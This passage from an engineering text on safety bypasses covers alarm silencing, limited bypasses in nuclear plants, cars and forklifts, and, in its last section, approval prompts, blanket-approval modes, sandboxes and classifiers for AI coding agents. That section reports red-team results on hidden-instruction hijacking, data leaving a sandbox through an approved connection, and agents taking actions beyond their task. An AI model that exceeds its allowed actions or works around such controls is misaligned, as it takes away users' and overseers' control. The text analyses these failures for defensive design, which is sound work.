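A timer alone isn't enough, because the battery may heat up faster than expected. At two degrees a minute, it would reach 68 °C by the end of the silence, leaving one minute to respond. The tone should therefore also return as soon as the battery reaches 65 °C, which in this case happens after 30 seconds. That leaves two and a half minutes, which is too little time for someone to walk to the truck, so the safety controller should disconnect the battery automatically if it heats up that quickly.

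With these considerations, the rights might look like this:

| Signal | Who may silence the sound | Longest silence | What stays visible | What brings the sound back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck stationary for over a minute | supervisor | 5 minutes | amber icon and the truck's position | end of the time, a second truck stopped in the same aisle, or a fire alarm |
| Battery at 64 °C | supervisor | 2 minutes | red icon, temperature and countdown | end of the time, or 65 °C |
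| Trucks offline | supervisor | 5 minutes | grey icons with the time of last contact | end of the time, or another truck going offline |
| Scanner fault, truck stopped | supervisor | until the end of the shift | red icon, and a lamp on the truck | shift change, or any movement of the truck |
| Bumper contact or emergency stop | anyone at the truck; the supervisor for 1 minute at a time | at the truck, until the reset | red icon, and a flashing lamp on the truck | end of the supervisor's minute if nobody has responded at the truck, a new contact, or any movement |
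| Truck moving after a stop command | nobody | none | red icon, and a flashing lamp on the truck | the sound continues until the truck stands still |
| Protective function bypassed | no sound to silence | none | lamp on the truck and an icon, which nobody can switch off | a sound starts if the truck moves outside the permitted area |

In the row for bumper contact, the supervisor's button silences the tone for only a minute at a time, so that the supervisor can make a call. The tone stops for good only when somebody presses a button on the truck, because a person who is there can see whether someone is hurt and needs quiet to help. Neither button releases the brake, since the stop stays latched until a separate reset.

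The silence button should also work on single occurrences of an alarm, as in the cockpit. If the supervisor silences the alarm for a stationary truck in aisle 3 and another truck's battery overheats, the second alarm must sound. One press can silence all the alarms on the screen at that moment, but it must not silence later ones. The warehouse has little use for a global "audio off", because the supervisor has other work and can't watch the screen all day. The manufacturer can leave the function out, or ship it disabled so that only the warehouse's management can enable it.

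Every silence and shelving should expire at the end of a shift, so the new supervisor hears whatever is still wrong. The first minute may be noisy. An on-screen list showing each alarm, who silenced it and why lets the two supervisors review them together before the outgoing supervisor leaves.

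## Replacing the blanket bypass with limited ones

Silencing an alarm leaves the stop working, but some jobs require bypassing the stop itself. When a forklift has halted with a rack post inside its scanner's inner zone, the supervisor can't restart it from the screen. Somebody has to bypass the scanner briefly, and the designer can provide a bypass that covers only this job.

### Why some bypass is necessary

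Testing a stop often means triggering it. If a technician checks a pressure sensor in a chemical plant by feeding it a false high reading, the plant will shut down every time unless the sensor is in bypass. Repair raises a similar problem, because a sensor that has been removed can't send a normal reading. Some protective functions would also prevent a machine from starting. A pump that stops automatically when the flow is too low can't start, because the flow is zero until the pump turns. Elliott gives much the same reasons in *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, a paper from the controller maker Schneider Electric, and expects the need for bypasses to continue.

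Bypassing safety systems is hardest to defend during start-up. Control Engineering's *When should you bypass your safety system?* notes that start-ups, shutdowns and transitions have always been considered the most dangerous periods in process plants, and questions what justifies suspending safety systems then. Starting the pump justifies bypassing only the low-flow stop, for the few seconds it takes the flow to build up. The pressure and temperature stops can stay on.

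Sometimes a bypass makes people safer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in *Issue 110 equipment protective devices engineered safety features*, separates two kinds of automatic shutdown on equipment such as emergency diesel generators. Essential shutdowns prevent damage that would disable the generator. Most of the others only keep it within a narrow range of ideal conditions, which matters little in an emergency, because a reactor that has lost its outside power is better off with a generator that runs badly than with none. Similarly, a cut-out that protects the forklift's motor from moderate overheating could be bypassed if the truck is blocking a fire door.

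If a warehouse forbade every bypass, the truck would still be stuck against the rack post. Many machines in the German inspections similarly left people no safe way to do the job. Under a ban, people in that position bypass the safety device with tape or wire, which has no warning lamp or time limit, and they have a reason to hide it.

In review guidance from 2007, the NRC rejects test procedures in which staff improvise a bypass by disconnecting wires or installing jumpers (temporary wires that bridge a contact) while a reactor is producing power. It says the design should typically let staff trip or bypass individual functions in each channel, so that they don't need jumpers.

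### The parts of a limited bypass

A limited bypass covers one function. If the scanner is blocking the work, the bypass suspends only the scanner and leaves the overspeed stop, the bumper and the brake monitoring active. The person requesting it gives a reason, preferably from a short list, because the reason determines most of the other conditions. Freeing a stuck truck takes a few metres of slow movement, while finding an intermittent fault may take an hour. The reasons also help identify recurring problems. If 30 of 35 requests in a month concern the same rack post, the site should move it.

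A named person other than the one doing the job approves the request. Naming a person rather than a department gives the night shift someone to call to ask whether a bypass is still necessary. The approver must also be quick to reach, or the night shift will go back to defeating the switch with tape.

The compensating measure has to address the same hazard as the bypassed function. A person who watches the path and can stop the truck immediately can replace a scanner, though less reliably and only at a speed that leaves time to react. A high-visibility vest can't, because the truck can't detect it.

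While the protection is off, a continuous indication shows this at the machine and on the supervisor's screen. The bypass also expires unless somebody requests it again, so if people forget about it, the truck stops instead of running unprotected.

The last limit is a cap on how many bypasses can be active at once. Compensating measures rely on the same few people, and a supervisor who can watch one slow truck on a camera can't watch four. A second bypass on the same truck can also be far more dangerous than the first. With the scanner off, the bumper is the only automatic protection left for someone in the truck's path.

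No bypass should be able to disable the emergency stop, because it is the one protection that everybody nearby can still use while another function is off. The designer can wire the button's contacts directly into the circuit that holds the two contactors closed, so that no program setting can keep the motor powered once someone presses the button. Under the NRC's guidance for reactors, a computer failure should similarly not prevent people from starting a protective function by hand. If the button is broken, the truck shouldn't drive, but colleagues can release the brake by hand and tow it away.

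### Bypasses that end by themselves

IEEE 603, a standard for nuclear safety systems, distinguishes two kinds of bypass. An **operating bypass** suspends a function during plant states, such as start-up, when it is unnecessary or would get in the way. A **maintenance bypass** takes equipment out of service for testing or repair.

An operating bypass has to end automatically when the conditions for it no longer hold. According to the NRC, this means the reactor operator has no role in removing it. The NRC's *Branch Technical Positions (PSB)* (1981) gives an example, based on an earlier IEEE standard. Some reactors have tanks of water that flood the core if cooling water leaks out. A motor-driven valve separates each tank from the reactor. The tank can't flood the core while the valve is closed, so the NRC treats the closed valve as an operating bypass.

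The valve must open by itself when the reactor's pressure rises past a set value, so the bypass ends even if everybody has forgotten it. Staff may close the valve briefly while the reactor is under pressure, within limits set by the plant's licence conditions, but it must still open by itself if the safety system calls for water. The control room displays the valve's position, and a sensor on the valve triggers a separate alarm whenever the valve isn't fully open.

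A simpler rule applies to cars. UN Regulation 152, the international regulation on automatic emergency braking in cars and vans, allows the manufacturer to provide an off switch, which might be needed when a mechanic tests the car on rollers, for example. Switching off the automatic braking must take at least two deliberate actions and must be impossible above 10 km/h. A warning light stays on while it is off, and it turns back on the next time the car is started. An automatic restart of the engine at a traffic light doesn't count as a new start.

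Restoring automatic braking at every start keeps a driver who turned it off once in annoyance from losing the protection for years. The rule is much weaker on a long drive, because the braking can stay off for hours until the driver parks. A warehouse forklift that runs day and night and charges itself could go weeks without a restart, so its bypass needs to expire even if nobody switches the forklift off.

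### Automatic muting, step by step

Automatic muting is the most limited kind of bypass, because it lasts only seconds and the control system starts and ends it. Suppose a light curtain guards the exit of the wrapping machine, and a belt carries each wrapped pallet, 1.2 m long, out through the curtain at 0.25 m/s. Sensors 1 and 2 are inside the machine, 0.5 m and 0.1 m before the curtain, and sensors 3 and 4 are outside, 0.1 m and 0.5 m beyond it.

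The controller mutes the curtain when sensors 1 and 2 are both detecting something and sensor 1 started first. It keeps the curtain muted as long as both sensors of either pair detect the pallet.

| Time | Position of the pallet | Light curtain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | front reaches sensor 1 | active |
| 1.6 s | front reaches sensor 2 | muted, lamp on |
| 2.0 s | front enters the curtain | muted |
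| 4.0 s | front reaches sensor 4, with sensor 3 already covered | muted |
| 4.8 s | rear leaves sensor 1 | muted, now because of sensors 3 and 4 |
| 6.8 s | rear leaves the curtain | muted |
| 7.2 s | rear leaves sensor 3 | active, lamp off |

Someone walking in from outside reaches sensor 4 first, which is the wrong order, so the curtain stops the machine as usual. Someone walking out reaches the sensors in the right order but is usually too slim to cover two of them at once, since they are 0.4 m apart. A person carrying a long box could cover both, so the controller also requires the second signal to arrive between one and three seconds after the first. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers the 0.4 m in a quarter of a second, which is too soon to trigger muting.

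Muting lasts 5.6 seconds in normal operation, so the designer might set a limit of eight seconds. If the belt jams with a pallet in the curtain, the curtain becomes active again when the limit expires, detects the pallet and stops the machine. The limit also prevents anyone from keeping the curtain muted by taping over sensors 1 and 2. To clear the jam, a worker needs a hold-to-run control, which moves the belt only while the worker keeps it pressed.

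The lamp warns people nearby that the curtain will not respond to them, but it doesn't protect anyone who overlooks it. The sensors also can't detect a person who squeezes past the pallet or rides out on top of it. Fences therefore have to leave gaps on both sides of the pallet that are too narrow for a person to fit through.

### Taking one channel out for repair

A maintenance bypass has to last until the repair is finished, so it can't end when a pallet has passed. Reactor designers rely instead on having enough other channels. In the NRC's example, a protective function has four channels and acts when two of them agree. If staff bypass one, two of the remaining three must agree, so the function still works if one more channel fails.

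With three channels instead of four, bypassing one leaves two that must both vote to stop, so a failure in either one disables the function. Setting the channel under repair to "trip" instead makes it a permanent vote for stopping, so one vote from either of the other two is enough.

The earlier truck with three sensors, two of which must agree before it stops, shows how much this choice matters. With the same error rates as before and one sensor out for repair, the remaining two give these results, assuming that they fail independently:

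| Setting for the removed sensor | Hazards missed | Chance of a spurious stop in an eight-hour repair |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | 1.99% | 0.0008% |
| Trip | 0.01% | 1.6% |

Setting the sensor to "trip" reduces missed hazards about two hundredfold and causes one spurious stop in roughly 60 repairs. That is a very good tradeoff for a truck. In a chemical plant, a single spurious shutdown may be expensive and itself hazardous, so the bypass may be the better choice. If plastic wrap is triggering the sensors, the truck will stop far more often than the rate in the table.

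Engineers disagree about how much redundancy must remain during maintenance. According to NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2009*, the 2009 edition of IEEE 603 dropped the requirement that the system withstand a single failure during maintenance. The NRC proposed to adopt that edition with its own conditions on maintenance bypass. It has since turned to the 2018 edition, which is the subject of its draft guide *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025).

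A bypass may be harmless until two other things happen. The NRC records that in October 1996, while the reactor was at full power, the operator of the Arkansas Nuclear One plant discovered such a combination: one protection channel in bypass, a loss of outside power and a single further failure. An engineer who checks each of these separately may find nothing wrong. Every additional bypass multiplies the combinations that somebody has to check, which is another argument for the cap.

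### Showing that a protection is off

At Three Mile Island in 1979, closed valves kept emergency water from reaching the steam generators for the first eight minutes of the accident, and the operators didn't know the valves were closed. Investigators concluded that the delay had little effect on the damage, but it added to the confusion. US rules that followed the accident, as quoted by the NRC, call for "automatic indication of the bypassed and operable status of safety systems".

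Regulatory Guide 1.47 explains how a plant can comply. Above all, the bypass indication should be automatic, because a technician who forgets to end a bypass may also have forgotten to write it on the whiteboard. In 2015, NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* found no reason to change the guide, and the draft of December 2025 still lists it.

The hard part is deciding what the indicator should monitor. The NRC reports that its staff objected to one plant's design because the indicators for some safety systems stayed dark when a supporting system, such as the diesel generators or the cooling water supply, was in bypass. A pump can't run without electricity, even if no one has touched the pump itself. Similarly, a forklift lamp wired only to the scanner's bypass switch would stay dark if a technician pulled the scanner's fuse. The safety controller should therefore light the lamp whenever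 the truck can move without a working scanner.

Under the NRC's 1981 positions, the indicators should also let the operator determine the status of each safety system and whether the reactor may continue to run. If two reactors share a system, both control rooms need the indication. A fault in the indicator must not be able to disable the protection, and staff must be able to check that the indicator works. Procedures should not require immediate action based on the indicator alone, because it normally meets lower standards than the safety system and may be wrong.

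For the warehouse, these conditions suggest a lamp with its own output from the safety controller and a brief lamp test at every start. If the lamp burns out, a bypassed truck looks the same as one with all its protection on, so the controller should also measure the lamp's current and block the bypass when the lamp is broken.

### What an uncompensated bypass costs

How long a bypass may last depends on how often the function would fail anyway. Take the truck's overspeed stop, which rarely has to act, and give it the hidden-failure rate from the earlier example, with monthly tests. Its probability of failure on demand is about p = 0.0008. If it spends a share b of the time in bypass with nothing in its place, the overall probability is

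F = b + (1 − b)p

A month has about 730 hours. With eight hours of bypass a month, b = 8/730 ≈ 0.011, so

F ≈ 0.011 + 0.989 × 0.0008 ≈ 0.012

The function fails on about 1.2% of demands instead of 0.08%, roughly fifteen times as many. That moves it from the safety integrity level (SIL) 3 range to the SIL 1 range, although every part is as reliable as before.

| Bypass per month | Compensating measure | Demands on which the protection fails | Range |
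|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.08% | SIL 3 |
| 8 minutes | none | 0.10% | SIL 3, barely |
| 8 hours | fails one time in ten | 0.19% | SIL 2 |
| 8 hours | none | 1.2% | SIL 1 |
| 72 hours | none | 9.9% | SIL 1, barely |

Nine minutes of bypass a month would push the function out of SIL 3. Better parts would help little, since even a perfect function would fail on 1.1% of demands if it spent eight hours a month in bypass. But even a mediocre compensating measure, which fails one time in ten, would remove more than four fifths of the failures.

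The calculation assumes that demands are no more common during a bypass than at other times. This is optimistic, because people often use a bypass when the machine is already malfunctioning. If demands were five times as frequent during a bypass, the uncompensated figure would rise from 1.2% to about 5.3%.

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, therefore emphasises measures that compensate for a bypass. In the passages that Elliott reproduces, a plant may continue to run with a device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures are in place and adequate. Operators must know what to do before and during a bypass and before removing it, and how long it may last. The design must minimise the need for bypasses while hazards are present, protect the bypass controls with key locks, passwords or similar means, and show when a function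 is in bypass.

The standard requires procedures to state a maximum bypass time, and the consultancy Kenexis says you cannot leave a device in bypass forever. But the standard mentions automatic enforcement of time limits and a cap on simultaneous bypasses only in a note, as things a designer can consider. Without automatic enforcement, someone has to keep track of the time. For a machine that can safely stop, like the forklift, there is little reason not to let the controller enforce both limits.

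Elliott argues for replacing key switches with software, because anybody with the key can turn a switch, people turn the wrong one, and the switch keeps no record. These complaints are plausible, though Schneider Electric sells such software and the paper gives no figures on how often the mistakes happen. One advantage of a physical key over software is that someone has to be there to turn it. The forklift can combine the two, with a key at the truck and a controller that records each use.

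### Hardware that resists defeat

A limited bypass works only if it is easier than an improvised one. Designers can make the permitted bypass quick to use and the switch on a guard hard to defeat. ISO 14119, the standard on interlocks, covers several ways to do the latter.

The simplest interlocks detect any suitable object, so a proximity switch that reacts to metal will signal that the gate is closed if someone tapes a coin to its face. A **coded actuator** is a part fixed to the gate that works only with certain switches, because of its shape or the radio tag inside it. ISO defines three levels of coding: low (up to 9 different codes), medium (10 to 1,000) and high (more than 1,000). A spare actuator from another machine will work about one time in nine if there are nine codes, but less than one time in 1,000 at the high level.

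Coding doesn't help if someone unscrews the machine's own actuator from the gate and leaves it in the switch, because the switch still reads the correct code. The designer therefore also has to rivet or weld the actuator on, or use screws that turn only one way. ISO's definition of defeat includes removing parts with common tools such as screwdrivers and pliers, and it counts spare actuators among the readily available objects someone could use.

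In a **trapped-key** system, a key stays locked in one device until the machine or gate is in the right state. The worker turns the machine's key to "off" to release it, then uses it to open the gate. The key then stays locked in the gate, and the machine can't run without it. If the machine takes time to stop, a delay unit can hold the key for a set period. Where a person can be completely inside the fence, the gate can release a second, "personnel" key for that person to carry, and nobody can restart the machine until that key is returned.

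A **plausibility check** compares a signal with what normal work should produce. If a machine has made 200 parts and the switch on its loading gate has never signaled an opening, somebody has probably defeated the switch.

| Measure | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Coded actuator | coins, magnets, most actuators from other machines | the machine's own actuator, if someone can remove it |
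| Concealed mounting, behind a cover or out of reach | a quick bypass in passing | someone with time and tools, who may then leave a bypass that inspectors can't see either |
| Trapped key | opening the gate while the machine runs; a restart while someone holds the personnel key | a spare or master key; a second person who enters without a key |
| Plausibility check | a switch taped down or wired shut for a whole shift | a bypass that somebody removes and restores at each cycle |

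None of these measures removes the reason for the bypass, and a harder switch may only lead to a more thorough one.

Two of these ideas also apply to a forklift's scanner, although it has no gate. If the scanner and the safety controller exchange coded messages, nobody can bypass the scanner by unplugging it and fitting a plain plug that imitates the "field clear" signal. The controller can also check whether the scanner's readings are plausible. The measured distances to racks and walls should change as the truck drives, so if they stay the same for five metres, the scanner has probably frozen or somebody has covered it.

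### The key in the programming position

Hardware protection does little if it is left in the wrong setting. In 2017, the Triton malware attacked safety controllers that had a physical key switch, but someone had left the switch in the position that allows programming. If it had been set to "run", the controllers would normally have refused the intruders' changes.

Programming mode can serve as a blanket bypass, since it lets anyone who reaches the controller change every function on it. A technician who needs to bypass one sensor should never have to use it. Elliott cites advice from the certification body TÜV to keep programming tools separate from those for maintenance overrides. The key switch should also have the same limits as any other bypass, including a warning on the supervisor's screen and an alarm after a set time. If the lock releases the key only in the "run" position, technicians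 can't take the key away while the controller is still in programming mode.

### From "disable safety" to a recovery mode

The forklift's "disable safety" setting served several purposes. The designer has already dealt with the plastic wrap. Technicians also used the setting to walk beside a moving truck and watch its brake. A small camera at the brake lets them watch it without that risk while the scanner stays on. The remaining purpose is recovering a stuck truck, and the setting can become a recovery mode for that.

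| Part | "Disable safety" | Recovery mode |
|---|---|---|
| Functions bypassed | scanner, bumper and overspeed stop | scanner |
| Reason | none asked | truck stuck with an object in the inner zone |
| Approver | nobody | the supervisor on duty, by name |
| Compensating measure | none | 0.3 m/s, and an enabling switch held by someone who can see the path |
| Indication | none | flashing lamp on the truck, icon on the screen |
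| Expiry | none | zone clear, 5 m travelled or 3 minutes, whichever comes first |
| Cap | none | one truck in the warehouse at a time |

The technician turns a key at the truck and plugs in the hand control with the three-position switch. The supervisor looks at the camera image and approves the request. The truck then moves only while the technician holds both the switch and a direction button.

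The low speed is necessary because a person has taken over the scanner's job. If the technician needs one second to notice a colleague and let go, and the truck another 0.2 s to start braking, the loaded truck travels

0.3 × 1.2 + 0.3² / (2 × 0.75) = 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42 m

At 1.5 m/s the truck would travel 3.3 m. At the low speed it also needs only 12 cm to stop after contact, so a bumper that gives way by 15 cm lets it stop before the rigid chassis reaches a person's leg. If the bumper is already pressed against the rack post, the control should allow movement only away from the post, and only after the technician has checked that nobody is caught.

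The first expiry condition comes from the operating bypass. Once the rack post is out of the inner zone, the scanner no longer triggers a stop, so the bypass ends and the truck waits for a start command. The 5 m limit ends the bypass if the truck remains too close to something. It also makes the mode impractical for deliveries, since a 60 m run would take twelve requests and a technician walking alongside with a hand on the switch.

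A supervisor who gets many requests may start approving them without checking them. The speed limit, the enabling switch and the bumper still work when this happens, so the designer shouldn't count the approval as the compensating measure. Reviewing the recorded requests monthly helps catch the habit.

### When the bypass expires during a repair

Suppose a technician has driven a truck out of the aisle in recovery mode and is kneeling beside it to replace the scanner when the three-minute limit expires. If expiry simply reactivates the scanner, the new scanner may detect nothing ahead, because the technician is beside the truck. The controller would then register the path as clear, and the truck could restart automatically.

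The expiry should therefore only remove permission to move. On expiry, the controller brings the truck to a controlled stop if it is moving, applies the spring brake and ignores both the hand control and the route planner. The hand control sounds a tone ten seconds before expiry so that the technician can finish a movement or stop in a better place.

To move the truck again in recovery mode, the technician makes a new request, which takes less than a minute. After the third request for one repair, the maintenance manager takes over approval from the supervisor and may have the truck towed to the workshop. To return the truck to normal driving, the technician has to show that the new scanner stops it for a test object, put the hand control back in its holder and give a separate start command, as after an emergency stop.

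Most of the repair doesn't need a bypass. While the truck stands still, the technician can switch it off and pocket the key, like the personnel key at a gate, so that no timer or command from the warehouse's network can start it. The technician needs the bypass only for the minutes when the truck has to move without a scanner.

A chemical plant may need the opposite rule when a bypass expires. If a bypassed sensor is reading high because a technician is working on it, restoring it automatically would shut down the plant mid-repair. Elliott describes software that blocks the removal of a bypass in this condition. This avoids a needless shutdown, but without a further limit the bypass could last indefinitely. When the permitted time ends, an alarm should therefore sound, and a named manager should have to either extend the bypass, with the compensating measures still in place, or order a planned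 shutdown.

The forklift's controller can do this without a manager because standing still is safe. If the technician goes home with the repair half finished, the morning shift will find that the truck won't move and its lamp is still flashing.

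## Approval prompts and blanket approval in software agents

Many software agents hold a risky step until a person approves it, and many also have a mode that lets every step through without asking. This mode closely resembles the forklift's "disable safety" setting. People turn it on because nearly every interruption turns out to be needless, which is much the same reason the night shift switches off the scanner.

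### How an approval prompt works

When an agent's model requests an action, the program around the model checks the request against its permission rules, then carries out the action, refuses it, or holds it and shows the user an approval prompt. After a refusal, the program notifies the model, which usually looks for another way to do the task.

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, its coding agent, Claude Code, could at first read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. The company thought this was workable because most users were developers, who can judge a command. Many users of its office agent, Cowork, can't do this, so Anthropic confined that agent's work to a virtual machine.

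Some approval prompts give the user very little information to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of "Allow this action?" with no context, which is the default in ChatGPT Actions and in Manus, a general-purpose agent. Even seeing the full command may not help, because it may only name a script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving such a command allows everything the script contains.

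A supervisor can silence a forklift alarm without affecting the brake, but an approval prompt both notifies the user and blocks the action. If the user no longer wants to be asked, the program needs a standing answer of yes or no, and "Always allow" sets it to yes.

### How "always allow" becomes a blanket bypass

Suppose the warehouse's purchasing agent asks to search the mailbox for a price list. The supervisor has seen this prompt twenty times and clicks "always allow". If the permission covers the whole email tool, the agent may now also send and delete emails.

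*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes the same problem with file tools, where one permission can cover both listing and deleting files. Restricting the permission to one project doesn't solve the problem, because it limits when the rule applies but not what the tool can reach. The permission also never expires, so a supervisor who only wanted to stop answering one harmless question has granted a blanket bypass.

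Such permissions are common in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some commands without a prompt. It adds that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad.

The broadest permission is a mode that skips all prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in this mode, according to the same company figures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* explains that some users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports the paper examined, and uninformative prompts played a part in 31.

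### The permission modes of Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code has six modes, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). They differ in what happens to an action that no specific rule covers:

| Mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| manual | the user gets a prompt |
| acceptEdits | changes to project files go ahead, and most other actions need a prompt |
| plan | the agent may read files and propose a plan, but not change anything |
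| auto | a second model, the classifier, allows or blocks the action |
| dontAsk | the program refuses without a prompt |
| bypassPermissions | the action goes ahead without a prompt |

Both of the last two modes end the interruptions. The difference is the standing answer, which is no in "dontAsk" and yes in "bypassPermissions".

Since version 2.1.283, new Claude Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan unless someone has chosen another mode. A project's own settings file can't switch on auto or bypass mode. If the file specifies bypass mode, the session starts in manual mode. This restriction matters because developers often download projects from strangers. Anthropic had received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to trust anything. Claude Code now waits for that agreement before it processes a project's settings.

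Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also combines approval modes with fixed rules and a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can work. Its Auto-review mode roughly corresponds to Claude Code's auto mode, and its Full Access mode to bypass mode.

Changing the default mode doesn't stop users from choosing another. Anthropic lets administrators set a default for the whole organisation or turn off auto mode, but neither setting alone rules out bypass mode. Claude Code has a separate managed setting that disables it, and Codex lets administrators list the approval and sandbox modes that users may choose. Both products change quickly, so administrators should confirm after each major update that an ordinary account still can't start a mode that skips all approvals.

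### The evidence on habitual approval

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the company's August 2026 figure was 97%. Both figures are self-reported, and neither proves that people click without reading. If 5 prompts in 1,000 concern a harmful action, a perfectly attentive user will reject those 5 and approve 99.5% of the prompts.

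In a test that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt per session with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with real files. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain a drop from 17% to 5% within a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

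The results also show that a tired reviewer adds little to a classifier. Testers refused six commands that the classifier would have allowed. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

Some users may be replacing prompts with another kind of supervision. In Anthropic's 2026 study of its own usage data, new users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, and the share rose above 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% to 9% of work steps. Anthropic thinks experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That's reasonable when a mistake unfolds slowly in a file they can restore, but stepping in can't undo an email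 the agent has already sent.

Independent studies using different kinds of evidence also find a lot of careless approval. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%. A careful code reviewer can therefore miss harm that happens while the agent is working, such as a deleted database, because it may leave no trace in the code.

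Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The survey relied on self-reports, and its sample was not representative.

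In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used records of reviewers' actual decisions to compare early and late reviews of code that agents submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into their comments. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was good, but Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload fits the data better. Code review is also a slower and more deliberate task than answering a permission prompt.

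*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the most troubling result for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by asking for approval less often. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task.

| Who decided | Average number of prompts | Actions beyond the task that went ahead |
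|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18 | 40% |
| A model first, then the participant for doubtful actions | 10 | 46% |
| Standing rules by the participant: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 60% |

Seven of the ten prompts in the second group concerned an action beyond the task, compared with seven of 18 in the first, but the second group's participants blocked no more of these actions than the first group's. The standing rules did worst, mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the actions beyond the task that came up.

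These actions weren't all harmful, though. One was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people might welcome. The day was also short and used no real money, so the study provides little evidence about fatigue over weeks. But it suggests that people need to know why an action is unusual, and that a prompt about a plausible extra action may not stop them from accepting it.

### Confining the agent

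One remedy is to let the agent work freely inside a sandbox, where it can do little harm. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Claude Code could change files in the project folder and connect to approved servers without asking, and a prompt appeared only when it tried to go beyond those limits. The 84% figure is self-reported and measures interruptions, not harm prevented.

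The sandbox needs limits on both files and network connections. An agent with open network access could send out a password it finds, and one with access to the whole disk might be able to change the settings that restrict its network access.

An agent in a sandbox can still ruin the files in the project folder, so the user needs a backup. The sandbox may also cover less than the user thinks. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* explains that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands, while the agent's file tools and connections to other services run directly on the user's computer. Putting the whole program in a container or virtual machine restricts those too.

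An approved connection can also allow more than its approver intended. Outsiders reported that files could leave Cowork's sandbox through a connection to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to function. Anthropic then restricted that connection to requests from the user's own session. It now treats approval of an address as permission for everything that can be done through it. If the purchasing agent is allowed to connect to a supplier's website to read prices, it may also be able to place orders there.

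### Letting a classifier decide

In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit files in the project without a check. Most other actions go to the classifier. Its fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage rechecks what the first one blocked. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's requested actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

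Anthropic published these results for an early version:

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on about nine misses out of 52, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. All three test sets are Anthropic's own.

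In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. If the supervisor writes "tidy up the supplier list", the classifier may treat that as consent to delete half the list. It can also fail when a fraudster has tricked the user into typing the harmful request, because the action then matches what the user asked for. In an internal exercise, Claude Code carried out such a request in 24 of 25 attempts. Limits on what the agent could reach would have worked whoever made the request.

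Later results look better. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in material they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode.

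This comparison is weak evidence about the two modes because the models also differed. In bypass mode, with no classifier, only 0.09% of the attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded on average. Anthropic also commissioned the test and published the results. Willison agrees that a classifier is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation. He notes that 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study would still have gone through.

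Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user when the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Entering this mode also suspends the broadest "always allow" rules, which would otherwise let commands skip the classifier.

### Asking only about actions that are hard to undo

The third remedy reserves prompts for actions that are irreversible or affect someone outside the organization, such as a payment, a permanent deletion or an email. This suits the purchasing agent well, because it can draft any number of orders and the supervisor only has to review one when it is about to be sent.

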